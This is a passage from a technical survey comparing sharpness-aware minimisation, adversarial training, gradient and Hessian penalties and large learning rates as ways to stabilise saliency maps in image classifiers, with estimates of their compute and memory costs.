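The argument for SAM also assumes that it leads to flatter weights, which several researchers have questioned. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer classifiers on CIFAR images and Tiny ImageNet. Using matched random seeds, they compared unregularised networks with networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM.

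They measured sharpness in three ways. Two, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, do not change under layer-by-layer rescalings such as the one from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1. The third averages the change in loss over 100 shifted copies of the weights. They also recorded how well the networks generalised, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, how robust they were to typical input perturbations, and how closely separately trained copies agreed.

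The regularised networks often ended in sharper regions than the unregularised ones and did better on the measures of generalisation and reliability. SAM was among the methods with both effects. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that flatness is not a general sign of quality. Among the unregularised networks, however, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance.

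Earlier findings on flatness are mixed. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. The two-weight example is a small case of this. Wen and colleagues argued in 2023 that SAM does not necessarily find flatter minima. In 2021, however, Stutz and colleagues linked average-case flatness to robustness against adversarial perturbations.

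SAM is designed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. The 2025 result uses different measures. The average over shifted weights uses a distance of only 0.005ρ, which is 200 times smaller, and does not single out the worst direction. A network can do well on SAM's objective and badly on this average, so the result does not show that SAM fails at its own objective.

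Confidence may explain some of the added sharpness. For a two-class network with logistic loss, the Gauss–Newton curvature with respect to the weights contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. This factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. An unregularised network that is extremely confident on its training data can therefore look 90 times flatter than a less confident one, even if the weight gradients of their scores have the same length. This extra confidence does not make the direction of a saliency map more stable.

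The dispute weakens the proposed explanation for SAM's effect on saliency maps more than it weakens the case for using SAM. If SAM makes a network's maps more stable even though its weights have become sharper by these measures, flatness in the general sense cannot be the reason. The reliability measures in the 2025 study concern predictions, so the study does not show whether the sharper networks had more stable maps.

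### Changes in what the map shows

SAM can also change which features a network uses, and so alter a saliency map before any attack. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied this in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Their two-layer model computes

f(x) = β·x, with βⱼ equal to the product of two weights, one from each layer.

In a linear model, the saliency map is the same vector β for every input. When a one-layer linear model is trained on linearly separable data, SAM and gradient descent end up with β pointing in the same direction. With two layers, β can change very differently during training under the two methods.

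Moon and colleagues trained the two-layer model on a single example with feature values of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Gradient descent increases the entry for the largest feature fastest. SAM's climb reduces the weights of the largest features most, which weakens their gradients at the shifted point. Up to a common rescaling of time, entry j grows at the rate

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

where μⱼ is the feature's value and n is the length of the weight gradient under the same rescaling. If every weight starts at 0.4 and ρ = 1, then n is about 7.8, and the initial growth rates are as follows.

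| Feature value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| SAM | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Under SAM, the smallest feature grows fastest at first and the largest one shrinks. As training continues, n increases and the order reverses, until the largest feature dominates. With a smaller starting value the whole map can collapse to zero, and with a larger one the largest feature leads from the start. The map therefore depends on the starting value and on when training stops, even though it is perfectly stable under input changes throughout training.

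Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the gradient-weighted activations of a convolutional layer. Training with gradient descent produced a map concentrated on the strokes of the digit, while training with SAM produced one that placed relatively more weight on faint and background pixels. They compared the maps visually and did not attack them.

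Testing SAM's effect on explanation robustness requires attacking the saliency maps of a SAM-trained network. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this in 2026 and found a lower sensitivity score R for a ResNet-50 trained with SAM, but almost no change for a vision transformer.

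## Where the extra training time comes from

Adversarial training, curvature penalties and SAM all add forward or backward passes to every training step. Counting these passes gives a first estimate of how much longer training takes. Real runs can take longer than this estimate because software handles some passes less efficiently than others and a method may need more steps to finish.

### Counting the passes

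Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights. A backward pass to the inputs also takes one multiplication per layer, to carry the derivative from the layer's output back to its input. Training needs one more per layer, to combine that derivative with the layer's stored input and get the gradient for the weights.

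If every multiplication takes the same time, a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, a backward pass to the inputs takes 1, and a full backward pass to the weights takes 2. An ordinary training step therefore takes 1 + 2 = 3 units. This estimate ignores activation functions, data loading, memory traffic and the weight update.

SAM computes the weight gradient at the current weights and again after moving them in a direction that increases the loss, so a step takes 3 + 3 = 6 units of compute, twice as much as in ordinary training.

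One-step adversarial training takes 2 units to find the perturbation, one for the forward pass and one for the gradient with respect to the inputs. It doesn't need the gradient for the weights until the ordinary training step on the perturbed images, which takes 3 units. The total is 5 units, about 1.7 times as much as ordinary training. Each further attack step adds 2 units, so training with k attack steps takes 2k + 3.

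A gradient-norm penalty requires a forward pass and a backward pass to the inputs, which take one unit of compute each. The trainer must then differentiate through both with respect to the weights, which takes about twice as much compute as the passes themselves, or 4 units. The total is 6 units, the same as for SAM.

The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues requires another differentiation. After the forward pass and the gradient, their estimator differentiates v·∇f with respect to the input, where v is a random vector. This goes back through both passes and takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, bringing the total to 4. Differentiating the whole computation with respect to the weights adds another 8, for a total of 12. Without v, the trainer would have to repeat the second differentiation for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a training step would take more than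 6,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Attacking the saliency map during training takes more computation than attacking the prediction. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit, each attack step takes 4: 1 for the forward pass, 1 for a gradient, and 2 for the derivative of that gradient with respect to the input. The weight update compares the maps of two images and differentiates through both, which takes 3 × 4 = 12 units. The total for k attack steps and one weight update is therefore 4k + 12 units.

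| Training method | Sum | Cost per step | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1× |
| Adversarial, one step | 2 + 3 | 5 | 1.7× |
| SAM | 3 + 3 | 6 | 2× |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 | 2× |
| Hessian penalty, one random vector | 1 + 1 + 2 + 8 | 12 | 4× |
| Adversarial, 7 steps | 14 + 3 | 17 | 5.7× |
| Adversarial, 10 steps | 20 + 3 | 23 | 7.7× |
| Explanation-targeted, 10 steps | 40 + 12 | 52 | 17× |

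The scheme that Levine and colleagues tested on MNIST takes up to 15 attack steps from each of three random starts. If it uses all 45 steps, training takes 180 + 12 = 192 units, 64 times as many as ordinary training. This excludes the extra work when a step changes the predicted class and the attack has to try a smaller one.

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the ranking method R2ET, use a simpler rule. They estimate that the ratio of compute between adversarial training against explanation attacks and their penalty equals the number of attack steps, so ten steps would take ten times as much compute. The unit count gives a smaller ratio, because attack steps do not compute weight gradients. R2ET's reward for wide gaps reuses the map that its Hessian term already needs, so an R2ET step with the random-vector estimator would take about 12 units, compared with 52 for ten-step explanation-targeted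 training.

A more exact count barely changes the ratios for deep networks. In a fully connected network with L layers, an ordinary step takes 3L − 1 matrix multiplications, because training does not need the derivative with respect to the network's input. SAM takes 6L − 2 and the gradient-norm penalty takes 6L − 1. With 50 layers, that is 149 for an ordinary step, 298 for SAM and 299 for the penalty.

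*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) counts 9L − 5 multiplications per step for a network with L layers when the trainer penalises the gradient with respect to the weights and differentiates through that gradient. With 50 layers, that is 445 multiplications, about three times as many as in an ordinary step. SAM approximates this kind of penalty by computing a second ordinary gradient instead, which reduces the total by about a third.

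### Differentiating through a gradient

All of the gradient-norm penalty's extra training time comes from double backpropagation. Ordinary training can discard the results of a backward pass as soon as it has used them. With the penalty, the program must record every operation and result in the backward pass to the inputs, because the second differentiation goes back through that pass and then through the forward pass.

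*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* follows Drucker and Le Cun (1992) in treating this second differentiation as ordinary backpropagation through a longer chain. The chain runs from the input to the output and back, so it is about twice as long as the network and contains each weight matrix twice.

A model with two weights shows the effect of this. Let f(x) = a·s(b·x), where s is a smooth activation function. The saliency map has a single entry, ab·s′(bx), and its derivative with respect to b is

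a·s′(bx) + abx·s″(bx).

The term a·s′(bx) comes from the backward pass, which multiplies by b. The term abx·s″(bx) comes from the forward pass, where b determines the point at which the activation's slope is evaluated. With a ReLU, s″ is zero away from the kink, so only a·s′(bx) remains. But the forward pass still matters for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in a ReLU network, because the class probabilities depend on the weights.

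Automatic differentiation software follows the whole chain of calculations and may do unnecessary work. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derives rules that avoid some of it. These rules save roughly a third of the calculations for penalties on the squared entries of the Jacobian (the matrix of every output's gradient) when the activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are.

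Even with this saving, a Jacobian penalty is slow to train with when there are many classes. Etmann points out that it multiplies the time for double backpropagation by the number of classes. In the unit count, with C classes, one forward pass and C backward passes take 1 + C units, and training through them takes 3(1 + C). That is 11 times the ordinary training time for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 times for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. SSR, the eigenvalue penalty, has the same problem.

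### Memory

*Training DNNs in O(1) memory with MEM-DFA using Random Matrices* (2020) identifies stored activations, the values each layer passes to the next, as the main use of memory in backpropagation. The backward pass needs them to compute the weight gradients, so memory use peaks at the end of the forward pass and grows with the number of layers.

Double backpropagation must store the results of the first backward pass as well as the activations, and the two are about the same size. It also cannot free the activations during that pass, because the second differentiation uses them again. A gradient-norm penalty therefore needs roughly twice the storage of ordinary training. A Hessian penalty stores the results of about four passes, so it needs roughly four times the storage of ordinary training.

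For example, suppose a batch of images needs 8 GB for activations, and the weights and optimiser take 1 GB. Ordinary training then needs about 9 GB, training with a gradient-norm penalty about 17 GB, and training with a Hessian penalty about 33 GB. The Hessian run would not fit on a 24 GB graphics card without changes.

A developer who runs out of memory can split each batch into smaller parts and add up their gradients. The number of multiplications stays the same, but graphics processors often work less efficiently on small batches. The developer can also discard some stored values and recompute them when needed, which adds forward passes. Both methods make training take longer, and the pass count does not include this extra time.

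SAM needs much less extra memory because it finishes its first gradient before it starts the second, so it never holds two sets of activations at once. It does have to store either the original weights or the shift, which takes as much memory as a second copy of the model. This is minor for a ResNet-50, whose roughly 25 million weights take about 100 MB at 32-bit precision, but not for a model with 7 billion weights, which take 28 GB at 32 bits or 14 GB at 16 bits.

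Standard adversarial training also runs its passes one after another, so its peak memory is about the same as for ordinary training, apart from the little space the perturbed images take. Peak memory roughly doubles only if the program processes the clean and perturbed images together in one large batch. Attacks on the saliency map, however, need double backpropagation, which takes more memory at each step.

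Mehrpanah and colleagues say that explicit penalties and adversarial training both add prohibitive computing and memory overhead at scale, because both approximate second derivatives. The memory argument applies better to the penalties, since the attack in standard adversarial training uses only first derivatives and mainly adds training time.

### What measured times add

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training on an NVIDIA A100 GPU took about four times as long with the gradient-norm penalty as without it. The number of passes through the network accounts for only a twofold increase.

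Part of the difference could come from the number of steps. Each run stopped when the training loss reached a threshold, set separately for each combination of model and dataset. A penalised network is trained to reduce both the loss and the size of its gradient, so it may need more steps to reach the same loss. Training would take four times as long if the run needed twice as many steps and each took twice as long, or if it needed the usual number of steps and each took four times as long.

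There is also evidence that double backpropagation is slower than its pass count suggests. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) compares it with a finite difference, which estimates the gradient's length from the change in the loss over a short step. The finite difference takes 6 to 8 units, depending on how much computation the program reuses, and double backpropagation takes 6, so the finite difference should be no faster. On large networks, however, the study found the finite difference "considerably more efficient". A likely reason is that deep learning software is better optimised for ordinary backward passes than for differentiating through them.

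The count predicts differences in training speed more accurately when both versions of a method use double backpropagation. The two-gradient penalty of Joo and colleagues takes 12 units when training differentiates through both gradients, and 10 in their faster version, which differentiates through only one. By this count, the second version should train 20% faster, and they reported about 25%.

#### Does the factor of four apply to all three methods?

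Mehrpanah and colleagues are inconsistent about the extra training time. In one passage they say explicit penalties, adversarial training and SAM are about four times slower than ordinary training. But when they rank the methods by computation, they put explicit penalties highest, with adversarial training and SAM tied below. They attribute the extra computation for those two to a second backward pass.

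The factor of four is best supported for the penalty, since they also state it for that method alone. They attribute it to explicit methods usually needing second derivatives with respect to the input, but SAM and one-step adversarial training do not compute any. For SAM, they count two forward passes and two full backward passes, which comes to 6 units, or twice the computation of ordinary training.

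For adversarial training, they count two forward passes, one backward pass to the inputs and one to the weights, for a total of 5 units. This is correct for training on perturbed images alone. However, their written objective adds the loss on the clean image to the loss on the perturbed one, and each loss needs its own weight gradient, so their count leaves one out.

The corrected cost depends on how the program organises the work.

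| How the program handles the clean image | Cost per step | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| One backward pass gives both the perturbation and the weight gradient | 6 | 2× |
| Separate backward passes, one shared forward pass | 7 | 2.3× |
| Separate forward and backward passes | 8 | 2.7× |

Even the slowest of these methods takes well under four times as long per step as standard training. SAM and one-step adversarial training could still take four times as long in total if they needed more steps to reach the loss threshold. For SAM, that would mean about twice as many steps as standard training. The per-step figures are the better guide for a developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs.

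The number of steps can also change for reasons unrelated to robustness. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a perturbation limit of 0.0001 for their ResNet-50, on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. An image perturbed by so little has almost the same loss as the original, so the gradient nearly doubles if the program adds the two losses instead of averaging them. This has almost the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which could change how many steps the run needs.

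#### SAM and multi-step attacks at larger scale

Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026) also say in *EMASAM* that training with SAM takes twice as long as ordinary training, because each step needs two backward passes. They compare the efficiency of SAM variants by counting backward passes per step, so their figure supports the count of two passes but is not a separate measurement of training time.

In their largest experiment, they trained a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so ordinary training computes gradients for about 384 million images over the run, counting repeats. SAM computes a gradient twice for each image, which doubles the total to about 768 million.

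If an ordinary run of this size took one week, SAM would take two weeks by this count, and ten-step adversarial training would take nearly eight. More processors can share the images in a batch, but the attack steps must still run one after another, because each starts from the previous one's result. SAM's two gradients must also be computed in order for the same reason.

### The cost of choosing a setting

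Each method needs a setting that ordinary training does not have: λ for a penalty, ε for adversarial training and ρ for SAM. A value that is too small has little effect, and one that is too large can reduce accuracy. Finding a good value usually means training the network several times.

Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and searched over λ, ε or ρ, depending on the method. They favoured accuracy over stable maps when choosing networks. They selected the following values on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

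| Network | Penalty weight λ | Perturbation limit ε | SAM distance ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The same λ worked for both networks, but the values of ε differed tenfold and those of ρ sevenfold. A developer therefore cannot assume that a value found for one architecture will suit another, which limits how much time a search on a smaller network can save.

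The best value of ρ also depends on the goal. For accuracy, Ratchatorn and Tanaka trained standard SAM with ρ = 0.05, the value from the original SAM paper. Zhang and colleagues reported gains against prediction attacks with much larger values, such as 0.4. A published value chosen for accuracy may therefore work poorly for keeping saliency maps steady.

Ratchatorn and Tanaka used 27 training runs of 200 epochs each to choose ρ for their own version of SAM. They tried nine values, from 0.01 to 5, on a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 and repeated each setting three times. The best and worst averages differed by only about one percentage point, and the repeats at the best value had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so they could easily have chosen the wrong value if they had run each one only once. They kept the same ρ for all their other experiments, so they did the search only once.

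Every run in a search needs the extra computing at each step. A search of 27 runs would take as much computing as 54 ordinary runs with standard SAM, and as much as 207 with ten-step adversarial training. With a gradient-norm penalty, it would take as much as 54 ordinary runs based on the number of passes, or 108 if each run took four times as long, as Mehrpanah and colleagues measured. A search with one run for each of nine values would take a third as much computing.

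Checking the stability of the maps adds little to this. Mehrpanah and colleagues attack the maps of 500 images with ten steps each. At 4 units per step, plus 2 for the final map, this takes about 21,000 units per trained network. Imagenette has about 9,500 training images, so one epoch of ordinary training takes about 28,500. Since attacking the maps of each candidate network takes less computing than one epoch, there is little reason to choose a setting on accuracy alone.

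A low learning rate can also lengthen training. Mehrpanah and colleagues had to choose a low rate for their main comparison because several of the methods diverged at higher ones. If a penalty or SAM forces a developer to use a lower rate than ordinary training would allow, the run may need more steps, each of which already takes longer. Mehrpanah and colleagues also propose raising the rate as a way to steady the saliency maps with less computation, since it adds no passes.

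### The finished model runs at the same speed

None of the three methods slows the network after training. The perturbations, penalty terms and weight shifts are used only during training, and the finished network has the same layers and number of weights as one trained normally. A prediction still takes one forward pass, and a plain gradient map still takes one forward and one backward pass, or 2 units.

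Methods that stabilise the map at the time of explanation add computation to each explanation rather than to training. The noise averaging that Levine and colleagues favour, for example, needs no special training, but with 50 noisy copies of the input, a map takes 100 units of computation instead of 2.

Whether a gradient-norm penalty or averaging takes less compute depends on how many explanations the model will produce. Training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs takes 30 million units, and the penalty adds another 30 million by the pass count. Averaging over 50 copies adds 98 units per map, so it matches the penalty's extra compute after about 306,000 maps. If the penalty makes training take four times as long, the break-even point rises to about 918,000 maps. These figures leave out the search for λ, which can take more compute than the final training run.

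## Ways to cut the cost, including a larger learning rate

An ordinary training step takes three times as much computation as a forward pass. Some versions of adversarial training, gradient penalties and SAM reduce their computation towards that level by reusing a pass, approximating it or skipping it on some steps. A larger learning rate adds no passes. Most tests of the other shortcuts measured only prediction accuracy, so they don't show whether saliency maps stay as stable as with the full method.

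### Adversarial training with fewer passes

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) compute the attack using the same backward pass that updates the model's weights. Once that pass reaches the first layer, one more multiplication gives the gradient with respect to the input, from which they build the attack.

1. Add the perturbation left over from the previous step to a batch of images.
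2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient, and use the second to move the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Repeat on the same batch m times before taking the next one.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, so each update takes about 3 units, compared with 17 for seven-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took about 13 hours and seven-step training about 90. Both networks classified about 46% of attacked images correctly, and clean accuracy was 86% with free training and 87% with seven-step training. However, free training computes each perturbation with slightly outdated weights and trains the network on the same images several times in a row.

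*Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) went back to a single attack step, which takes 5 units, but started it from a random point within the permitted region. The model reached 45% accuracy under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training. Much of that speed came from lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter learning-rate schedule, not from the attack.

During one-step training, accuracy under a multi-step attack can fall to almost zero within a few hundred updates, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The one-step attack stops working because training has bent the loss so that it is low at the image and at the end of the step but high in between.

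Such bending also affects the saliency map. The loss rises at first along the attack direction, because the attack follows the gradient. If the loss is no higher at the end of the step than at the start, it must fall somewhere in between, so its slope changes sign within the attack radius. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the loss is also the saliency map computed from the negative log-probability. In a collapsed network, the map's component along the attack direction therefore changes sign within that radius.

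Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured something close to this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They compared the loss gradients at an image and at a randomly shifted copy, and found that the two stopped pointing the same way when training collapsed. Their remedy rewards aligned gradients, much like the angle criterion of Joo and colleagues. It prevents the collapse but needs double backpropagation, which cancels much of the saving in computation.

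The number of passes Mehrpanah and colleagues report for adversarial training also implies a single attack step, so their sensitivity scores are for a version that takes little compute. But their perturbation limit for the ResNet-50 is so small that more steps would probably have strengthened the attack only slightly.

### Cheaper penalties

A penalty on the full Jacobian is slow when there are many classes, because it needs a backward pass for each one. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replace it with a random projection. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class, combine the logits into the single number v·z, and penalise

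C·‖∇ₓ(v·z)‖²,

where C is the number of classes. This equals the full penalty on average and takes 6 units however many classes there are.

The estimate for one image can be poor. With 10 classes, it is exact if the Jacobian stretches all 10 output directions equally, but its standard deviation is 122% of the true value if the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images, each with its own v, reduces this to about 12%.

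Finite differences avoid double backpropagation for the gradient-norm penalty. With a step of length h along the loss gradient's unit vector u, the training loss becomes

ℓ(x) + (λ/h)·[ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x)] = (1 − λ/h)·ℓ(x) + (λ/h)·ℓ(x + hu).

When λ equals h, the clean loss cancels, leaving one-step adversarial training with radius h. The two approaches therefore differ only in how they weight the clean and perturbed images. The approximation also adds ½h times the curvature along u, so it penalises more than gradient length.

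The saving is smaller for curvature penalties. Comparing gradients at two points takes about as much computation as the random-vector Hessian penalty, so it mainly saves memory.

A trainer can also apply the gradient-norm penalty to only every kth batch, so that the average step takes 3 + 3/k units. With k = 16 that is 6% more than ordinary training, or 19% more if a penalised step takes four times as long as an ordinary one. Keeping the same average penalty strength means multiplying λ by k on those batches, which makes the updates more uneven.

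In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2020) penalised the input gradient of the discriminator, the network that judges whether an image is real, only once every 16 batches and saw no harm to the generated images. They did not study saliency maps, and a penalty may need to be applied more often to steady a saliency map than to keep an image generator stable.

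### SAM without the second gradient

SAM spends half its computation on an extra gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift the weights. Ratchatorn and Tanaka compared several ways to avoid some or all of this computation. SS-SAM computes the extra gradient on a random half of the steps, which brings the average to 4.5 units. AE-SAM uses the local shape of the loss to determine when to compute it. MSAM instead reuses the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients. Ratchatorn and Tanaka object that MSAM relies on ordinary steps overshooting a minimum, which may not always happen.

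Their own method, EMASAM, uses an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. After every update, the average θ̄ becomes 0.99·θ̄ + 0.01·θ, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. The next gradient comes from the point

θ′ = θ̄ + ρ·(θ − θ̄)/‖θ − θ̄‖,

and the trainer uses it to update the current weights θ. The averaged weights become the finished model. Each step takes 3 units, plus memory for a second copy of the weights.

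Unlike SAM, EMASAM does not choose its perturbation to raise the loss. If the current weights lie exactly ρ from their average, θ′ equals θ and the update is ordinary gradient descent. If they lie closer, θ′ overshoots them, which may raise or lower the loss. For example, with the loss ½θ², θ = 1, an average of 1.2 and ρ = 0.3, SAM would move to 1.3, where the loss is higher, but EMASAM moves to 0.9, where it is lower. When the weights oscillate across a valley, however, their average lies near the bottom, so overshooting does raise the loss. EMASAM therefore resembles SAM only in some phases of training.

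The table gives test accuracy from their experiments.

| Method | Backward passes per step | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 77.21% | 76.45% | 69.16% |
| SAM | 2 | 79.41% | 76.71% | 71.19% |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 on average | 79.91% | 76.64% | 69.58% |
| AE-SAM | between 1 and 2 | 78.82% | 76.68% | 72.06% |
| MSAM | 1 | 78.16% | 75.83% | 71.59% |
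| Weight averaging alone | 1 | 81.50% | 76.51% | 71.04% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 82.34% | 76.87% | 72.00% |

On CIFAR-100, averaging the weights without any shift gives 4.3 of the 5.1 points that EMASAM gains over ordinary training. The EMASAM figure is the best from a search over nine values of ρ, four of which did worse than averaging alone. The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet are close together, and no repeat runs are reported. With a wider ResNet on CIFAR-100, SAM beat EMASAM by 84.05% to 82.96%.

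Replacing EMASAM's direction with a random one lowered ViT-B/16 accuracy to 46.67%, so the direction matters. This does not show that EMASAM finds flatter weights, because with a random shift the gradient is also computed far from any weights that training has visited. Ratchatorn and Tanaka did not report sharpness or training times, or test saliency maps.

Another option is to use SAM only at the end of training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that using it for just the last few epochs gave nearly the same accuracy and sharpness as using it throughout. Using it for the last 5 of 200 epochs would add only 2.5% to the computation.

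Switching to SAM late in training may still produce different maps from using it throughout. In the two-layer model of Moon and colleagues, SAM favours small features early in training, while the weight gradient is short. Once the gradient's length reaches 100 with ρ = 1, SAM slows the growth of features with values of 4 to 8 by only 4% to 8%, and the largest feature grows fastest, as it does in gradient descent. A run that switches to SAM at that point would miss the early phase in which SAM favours small features.

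### Why a large learning rate limits curvature

For a loss ½qθ² with a single weight θ and curvature q, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηq at every step. If q = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so θ changes sign at every step but approaches zero. If η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and θ moves further from zero at every step. Training is stable only if q is below 2/η.

Deep networks tend to approach this limit on their own. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review work on full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch for each update, the eigenvalue usually settles at a lower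 value.

A higher learning rate η lowers the ceiling on sharpness, which is 2/η. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a baseline rate of 0.005 and a large rate of 0.5, which give ceilings of 400 and 4. The ceiling has an effect only if sharpness would otherwise exceed it. If a network's sharpness would stop at 50, raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 400 to 200 but doesn't necessarily change the result.

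To connect this ceiling with saliency maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine two earlier results. For squared-error loss, Wu and Su showed that the trace of the weights' Gauss–Newton matrix, the sum of its eigenvalues, is at most 2/η at a minimum where SGD is stable. The parameter-to-input bound then divides this by c(x), the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous discussion of SAM:

largest input eigenvalue ≤ (trace for the weights) / c(x) ≤ 2 / (η·c(x)).

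If c(x) is 10 at both rates, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers the right-hand side from 40 to 0.4. Their Proposition 1 states that, under three assumptions, the expected input curvature itself is approximately no higher at the larger of two rates.

1. Training is close to convergence and linearly stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights do not grow.
2. The loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights and the inputs.
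3. The ratio c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises.

#### Gaps in the argument

The assumptions do not quite prove that a larger learning rate lowers the input curvature. In the proof, the curvature equals a ceiling minus some slack, and both shrink as the learning rate rises. The lower ceiling reduces the curvature, but the smaller slack increases it. Suppose c(x) = 1 and the rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the ceiling falls from 20 to 10. If the slack falls from 18 to 5, the curvature rises from 2 to 5.

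The argument therefore works only if the upper bound falls faster than the gap between it and the true value. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the weights' trace closely follows 2/η in practice, which would make the first bound nearly tight. They give no similar evidence for the second bound, which links the weights to the inputs.

They also ignore the curvature of the logits, arguing that a trained network gives its predicted class a probability p close to 1. But high confidence shrinks the part they keep about as much as the part they drop. In a two-class network, the factors are p(1 − p) for the kept part and 1 − p for the dropped part, or 0.0099 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Ignoring this curvature is exact inside a linear piece of a ReLU network, but the jumps between pieces violate the second assumption.

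#### The checks on MNIST

The rise in c(x) that Mehrpanah and colleagues found on their small MNIST network supports the third assumption. They also measured how sensitive that network's saliency maps were on 500 validation images throughout training, and higher learning rates gave steadier maps long before convergence.

That early effect makes the method more useful in practice, because a developer can benefit without training to convergence. Proposition 1 covers only the end of training, so something else may contribute to the early effect. Measuring the weights' trace and the input eigenvalue at each learning rate would have shown directly how loose each bound is.

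On a ResNet-50, raising the learning rate shortened the input gradients and lowered the sensitivity score R, with little effect on accuracy. Since R compares only the directions of saliency maps, shorter gradients alone cannot explain why R fell.

### Where the method stops working

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe Proposition 1 as a trend in expectation, so one network trained at a high learning rate can still have less stable maps than another trained at a low one. They exclude early training and highly unstable runs. They expect smaller gains when a network performs much better on its training data than on new data. The proposition assumes a constant learning rate, but their experiments lower it gradually.

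Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. In the ResNet-50 experiments, which increased the rate until training diverged, the most extreme rates made the maps less stable again. A developer therefore still has to search for a good rate, but each run in the search uses only ordinary training steps.

The proposition also does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, because they scale each weight's update separately. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1. Plain gradient descent is stable only for rates below 0.02. An optimiser that divides the first weight's update by 100 is stable up to a rate of 2, so a high rate no longer forces the curvature down. This seriously limits the proposition's use for vision transformers, which developers often train with AdamW, as Ratchatorn and Tanaka did.

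A vision transformer diverged even with SGD when Mehrpanah and colleagues applied one high learning rate to all its weights. They traced the problem to the classifier head, the final layer that turns the network's features into class scores. The largest curvature of that layer grows with the squared length of the feature vector, which tends to be long in these networks. They therefore gave the head a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the network.

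| Network and dataset | Baseline rate | Large rate, backbone | Large rate, head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The 10-to-1 ratio stayed the same throughout, so it needed no search. The increase in learning rate over the baseline varied widely, from a hundredfold for the ResNet-50 to only twofold for the backbone of the small transformer on STL10, a dataset with few labelled images. What counts as a "large" learning rate therefore depends on how high it can go before that particular network's training diverges.

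Separate learning rates for the backbone and head weaken the curvature limit on the head. In a fully connected network, small weight gradients in the backbone still limit the input gradient, because the parameter-to-input bound holds for each layer separately. Attention layers, which mix information between image patches, need a separate argument.

The method can also make attention maps, which some developers use to explain transformers, less stable. These maps show how much weight the network gives to each patch. In a standard transformer the weights are positive and sum to 1. An attacker can barely change them if they must stay nearly equal, but can shift them to other patches if they are free to concentrate on a few.

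Higher learning rates allow attention to concentrate on fewer patches. In the first attention layer of the ViT-B/16, the average entropy, which measures how evenly the attention weights are spread, fell from 5.3 at a learning rate of 0.001 to about 4 at 0.45. These values correspond to even spreads over almost 200 patches and about 55 patches. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the requirement that the weights sum to 1, training with a large learning rate steadied some attention maps, but only with one of the activation functions they tried.

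### Whether SGD seeks flat weights at all

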